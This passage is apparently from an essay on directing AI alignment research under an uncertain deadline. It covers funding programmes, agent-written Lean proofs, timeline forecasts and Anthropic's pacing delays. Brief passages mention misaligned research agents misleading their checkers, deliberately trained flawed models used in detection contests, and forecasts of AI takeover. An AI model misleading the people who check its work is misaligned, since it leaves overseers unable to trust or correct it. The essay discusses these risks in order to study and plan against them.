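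In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders to deal with what *About Project Tailwind* calls "critical, basic problems that no one owns". This is the delay in Bolton and Farrell's model, where a job goes undone because everyone waits for somebody else to do it. The funder publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see, sends out talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. One grantmaker writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that finding a founder and persuading them to take money for a new project takes much more staff time than judging incoming applications. Coefficient Giving says that staff time, rather than money, is now the main limit on its work.

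Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of funding, with $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and up to $200 million or more to expand one. A founder whose idea is going well can ask for the next stage after three months. Founders may also propose ideas that are not on the list, and the funder advises them to talk first to people already working on the problem, and perhaps join them, which should reduce duplication.

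These stages resemble the OSRD's short contracts, but a six-month radar contract ended with a device somebody could test. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they will have "limited feedback loops", that experts disagree on fundamental assumptions, and that their success at avoiding a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure. It will therefore have to judge projects partly by their founders when deciding which to expand. It can easily see whether a team has hired well and published papers, but a team on the wrong track can do both.

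### Smaller and looser schemes

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asks less of its applicants. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models by further training. The grants are for safety research on models whose weights (the numbers that determine how they behave) anyone can download. The company suggests research directions and calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose".

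Some of the suggestions are precise. One experiment would train a model in skills that help defenders against hackers, such as detecting attacks, and measure how much it had improved at both defence and attack. Another would filter dangerous information out of the training data and measure what dangerous abilities the model could still learn. Researchers are free to ignore these suggestions, but credits for one company's service make it easier to study questions that further training can answer, so the funder has some influence over method without prescribing one.

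The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, objects to centralisation itself, warning in *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* that AI is concentrating computing power, talent and decisions in too few hands. To counter this, it offers grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, along with office space and computing power at "nodes" in San Francisco and Berlin. It strongly prefers people who will work there in person.

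Its selection is more directive than the word "decentralised" suggests. Applicants have to fit one of its focus areas, use AI as the main engine of the work, and show how they can make meaningful progress quickly, preferably with concrete milestones in the next one to three years. It also wants high-risk projects, which is hard to combine with milestones because a team with little time left has less reason to try an approach that will probably fail. Applications closed on 31 October 2026, and review takes about three months, which is long for a project that has to deliver within a year.

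| Programme | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the method | What stops a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | OpenAI | The team | Executives, through computing budgets and finally by disbanding it |
| Alignment Project | The institute sets two broad goals and lists problems | Researchers | The grant runs out |
| Project Tailwind | The funder lists problems, and founders can propose others | Founders | The funder declines the next stage |
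| Thinking Machines | Researchers, within the safety of open models | Researchers, using the company's service | The credits run out |
| Foresight | The institute sets focus areas | Researchers, with AI doing most of the work | The grant runs out |

All the grant schemes leave most choices of method to researchers, as the OSRD did. Project Tailwind is the only one built around repeated decisions to continue or stop. The others rely on grants ending, which is simple and fair but cannot do what Oppenheimer did in 1944, when he moved people from a failing method to a better one.

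Coefficient Giving is also by far the largest of these funders, with an expected total for 2026 more than 25 times the Alignment Project's first round. It encourages founders to disagree with its list, but a researcher it turns down has few other places to ask for a similar sum. Project Hindsight's advice that every field should have more than one source of funds applies here.

### Agents with a proof checker

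AI agents could change what a central body can direct. They have no careers to protect and no favourite problems, and a sponsor can add more in minutes. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math showed how much agents can do when the target is fully defined.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. The new version is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. It has about 43.1 million lines, which would take almost 12 years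 to read at 10,000 lines a day.

Nobody has to read the whole proof, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks it. The staff gave the agents a blueprint that broke the theorem into milestones and smaller statements. An agent could use a statement that another agent had proved without knowing how the proof went or trusting whoever wrote it. Polanyi thought scientists coordinated by seeing how their pieces fitted together, and Lean makes the fit certain. It also catches human errors. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a flaw in a published argument that the project exposed and had to work around.

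Agents still need a good deal of steering in ordinary AI research. In OpenAI's September figures, people had stepped in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still decided which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents produced. An agent writing a research report may get no sign that its first attempt was bad, because nothing checks the report as strictly as Lean, which rejects bad attempts and so makes the agent try again.

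The company's November figures vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Engineers can test code, so being able to test the work is evidently not enough for agents to succeed. The averages may also overstate what agents can do on open questions. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the results and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would include much of alignment research.

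### What would stand in for Lean

Suppose four agents independently attempt a task on which each has a 46 per cent chance of success. By Nelson's formula, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.54⁴, or about 91 per cent. A sponsor benefits only if it can tell which attempt worked, because an attempt picked at random still has a 46 per cent chance of being successful.

An imperfect checker helps less as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. About 81 per cent of the accepted answers are correct when the success rate is 46 per cent, but only about 21 per cent are when it is 5 per cent. Running more agents adds correct and incorrect answers in the same proportion, and agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

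AI systems are poor candidates for the checker, at least by themselves. Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. In alignment, the agents doing the research might also be misaligned and have reasons to mislead. Lean would reject a false proof whether the agent that wrote it was hostile or careless, and any substitute would also need to judge answers without regard to who wrote them.

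Even with Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. In this case the statement was settled long before Axiom began, but alignment researchers are still arguing about what theirs should be. If researchers found the definitions RESI is looking for, agents could work on proofs and Lean could check them. The institute already plans to use agents to write and check proofs. RESI would also need guarantees that hold when people combine systems. A Lean proof remains valid inside a larger proof, but two AI agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together, a problem RESI lists as a subject to study.

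Researchers can already check solutions to some narrower problems. The Superalignment team proposed deliberately training misaligned models, and the people who plant a flaw in a model can tell whether a search has found it. A central body could have thousands of agents compete to find planted flaws, score the results automatically, and drop the methods that did worst. The agents would get better at finding the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant, which might or might not help them find other kinds.

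People have to read the results of everything else, as OpenAI's 2023 footnote implied. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. If a person needs two hours to check a day of an agent's work, each researcher would spend more than six hours of an eight-hour day checking, and adding agents would mostly add to the backlog of unchecked work.

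## The deadline that alignment research faces

The deadline for alignment research is the point at which somebody builds an AI system capable enough that people could not stop or correct it if it were misaligned. Nobody knows when that will happen, but wartime researchers did not know their deadlines either. In 1935 Watson-Watt did not know when the bombers would arrive, and Groves was racing to finish before Germany built an atomic bomb, which it never did.

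More unusually, the date could pass without most people noticing. An air raid or an armistice is hard to miss, but AI companies use new models in their own research before they sell them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to people who saw all of it.

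Outside tests are also getting more expensive. To measure what a model can do on long tasks, evaluators need people to attempt the same tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than $1 million.

The companies that do much of the alignment research also help set its deadline, because they can choose to train their next models later, whereas Britain could not make Germany delay its bombing until Chain Home was ready.

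### Evidence about the date

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks involve software. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year and would reach about 590 hours, or 15 working weeks, by March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher.

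The estimated doubling time is fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain. An error in the human times as large as the spread between individual testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but because growth is so fast, that would shift the date on which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) adds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth was therefore easier than it looked, though the best models are now well past that range.

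It is less clear how much the horizon shows about ordinary research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a factor of 33 would mean a lag of about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer.

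Forecasters, however, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. OpenAI's date was 18 months away when it described the goal in September 2026, so the same adjustment gives a range of March 2028 to March 2031.

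Some forecasts, however, predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions and estimated that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later revised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

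The group's dates have moved a good deal since then. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, Kokotajlo brought forward his middle estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August he gave a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, would arrive before 2029. By November, all the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

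Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They calculated that AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 per cent chance in even the fastest version of their model. A programme planned around their August dates would already have needed a new plan.

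Other people changed their minds too. Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people remain sceptical. These dates also refer to different events, and a superhuman AI researcher might exist for some time before any system became impossible to correct. The evidence makes a deadline within two or three years a serious possibility, but it doesn't establish which year a research director should plan for.

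### Choosing without a date

Suppose a funder can pay for a directed push, which improves methods that already exist, or for open exploration. The push succeeds with probability 0.2 whenever the deadline falls. Exploration succeeds with probability 0.05 if the deadline is near and 0.4 if it is far. If *p* is the chance that the deadline is near, exploration succeeds with probability

0.05*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 − 0.35*p*.

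This falls below 0.2 when *p* is greater than 0.2 / 0.35, or about 0.57. The push is therefore better only if a near deadline is somewhat more likely than a far one. The earlier example with a fixed number of periods showed something similar about short horizons. Here, though, two funders who agree about the research can still disagree about what to pay for because they expect different deadlines.

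The funder can also split the money equally between two efforts. Suppose each has 70 per cent of the chance of success it would have with all the money, the two succeed or fail independently, and one success is enough.

| Chance that the deadline is near | Push only | Exploration only | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 57% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
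| 90% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The split is best whenever *p* is between about 14 and 86 per cent, so a funder does not need a precise estimate of the date. This result depends on diminishing returns. If half the money bought only half the chance of success, the split would succeed with probability 0.19 at the 57 per cent mark, slightly worse than either effort alone.

A funder might instead explore now and switch to a push when the deadline gets close. Oppenheimer could do something like this in 1944 because he learned from the plutonium measurements when to switch. Alignment funders may get no such signal, or may get it too late for a push, so they would have to start earlier than they would like.

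The philosophers Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt both worked on the timing of such efforts about a decade ago. Ord pointed out in 2014 that people see distant dangers poorly, so detailed work done years ahead may address the wrong problem, which is clearer to people working close to the date. Setting a field's course is better done early, when it is easier to change, and so is training and recruiting people, because those benefits build up over time. On this reasoning, a directed push should come near the end, and if the deadline is close, there is much less reason to spend money on growing the field.

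In 2015 Cotton-Barratt argued that people should give early deadlines more attention than their probability alone suggests, because fewer people will have had time to work on them. If each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, the value of one more researcher preparing for a deadline is proportional to the deadline's probability divided by the total work done before it. Suppose, for illustration, that a near deadline has a 10 per cent chance and 1,000 researcher-years of work before it, and a far one has a 90 per cent chance and 20,000. One more researcher would do about twice as much good by preparing for the near deadline, although the far one is nine times as likely.

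AI strengthens this argument, since AI agents may do much of the later work if the deadline is far away. But the argument assumes that a little work always helps a little. If aligning a very capable system takes a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, extra researchers may barely improve the chance of meeting a near deadline.

### Whether more people shorten the work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in 2023 that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish in a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with the vision to pursue a promising direction chose a different one from everybody else, so their efforts did not add up. He concluded that the field probably needed a lot of time for one idea to lead to the next.

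Suppose one team would need ten years to solve a problem, and four of those years are work that must be done in sequence. Four teams could finish in five and a half years. A hundred teams would still need just over four, so hiring more teams could not meet a deadline three years away.

Other researchers accept Soares's examples but think he has generalised from the least settled part of the field. Several groups work on interpretability (studying a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers) and on scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge). Both areas have grown as more people joined. A direction that nobody else takes up after many years may also be a poor one. Newcomers could also reduce the problem Soares describes by adopting existing research plans more often instead of each devising their own.

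The two sides disagree partly about which research is valuable, since Soares thinks less of the directions that are easy to divide among researchers. Hiring more people is a sensible way to study the measurable failures of present models, but it helps much less in working out what an aligned superintelligence would be. A central body that adds people to the first problem may make fast progress on it without solving the second any sooner.

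AI agents could change this, because they may do each step faster as well as doing many at once. If they doubled the speed of every step in the example, the four years of sequential steps would take two. But the same agents also help to build more capable AI. If they doubled the speed of that work too, a deadline three years away would arrive in 18 months, and the researchers would still miss it. They would meet it only if the factor by which agents sped up alignment research was at least a third larger than the factor for capabilities work.

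Present evidence mostly suggests the reverse, because AI is improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Models have done poorly on two tasks that alignment researchers often do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

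A shortage of chips might favour alignment a little, because it would slow experiments on large models more than theoretical work, which needs few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into such a shortage, though he thinks one could still come later.

### Moving the deadline

A company or government can slow down the work that brings the deadline closer and leave researchers' choices alone. In the funder's example, lowering the chance of a near deadline from 60 to 40 per cent doesn't change the directed push's chance of success, but it raises exploration's from 0.19 to 0.26, which makes exploration the better choice. Slowing down is also the only thing that helps with steps that must be done in sequence.

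In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to favour slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the extra time well. He thought studying alignment on that period's models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong, and believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Ord's point about near-sightedness supports him, since time gained close to the danger is worth more than the same time gained earlier.

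In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. This is directed allocation by a private company, and how much those staff achieve depends partly on whether their efforts add together.

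The delay itself will probably move the deadline very little. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

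Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The table gives Lifland's estimates of the effect. It also includes estimates for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
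|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Even the 60-day wait gives only about a third of a year, against the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Both sets of estimates come from a model that had just failed badly to predict METR's findings, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The explanation for the small effect is more convincing because it does not depend on them. The six-week delay may still be useful in a way the estimates leave out, because it gives Anthropic time to improve the security and alignment of the delayed model before training it.

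A company can gain only a little time by slowing down alone. Amodei writes that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader's closest rival is two months behind, a six-month delay by the leader postpones the first dangerous system by at most two months, assuming the rival keeps to its schedule. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which makes the same point about competitive pressure and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once.

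Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks alignment needs many more years, far longer than the American lead over China. They disagree partly about how far alignment has got. Democratic countries might be able to do the remaining work by themselves if it takes a year or two on current models, but not if the field is still missing its basic ideas.

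Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry set the pace. Karpf points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. Amodei does want laws, outside testing and evaluators with almost the same access as employees. Until governments impose these measures, though, a company can lengthen or drop a delay whenever it likes, just as OpenAI failed to keep its promise of computing power for alignment.

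A regulator slowing AI development would have an easier target in one respect than a director of alignment research, since computing power could in principle be measured. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that block a model until it is safe enough, because nobody can yet assess a model's risks without contested judgements. Inspectors would count chips and the days they run, though they would need access to the companies' data centres and to China's.
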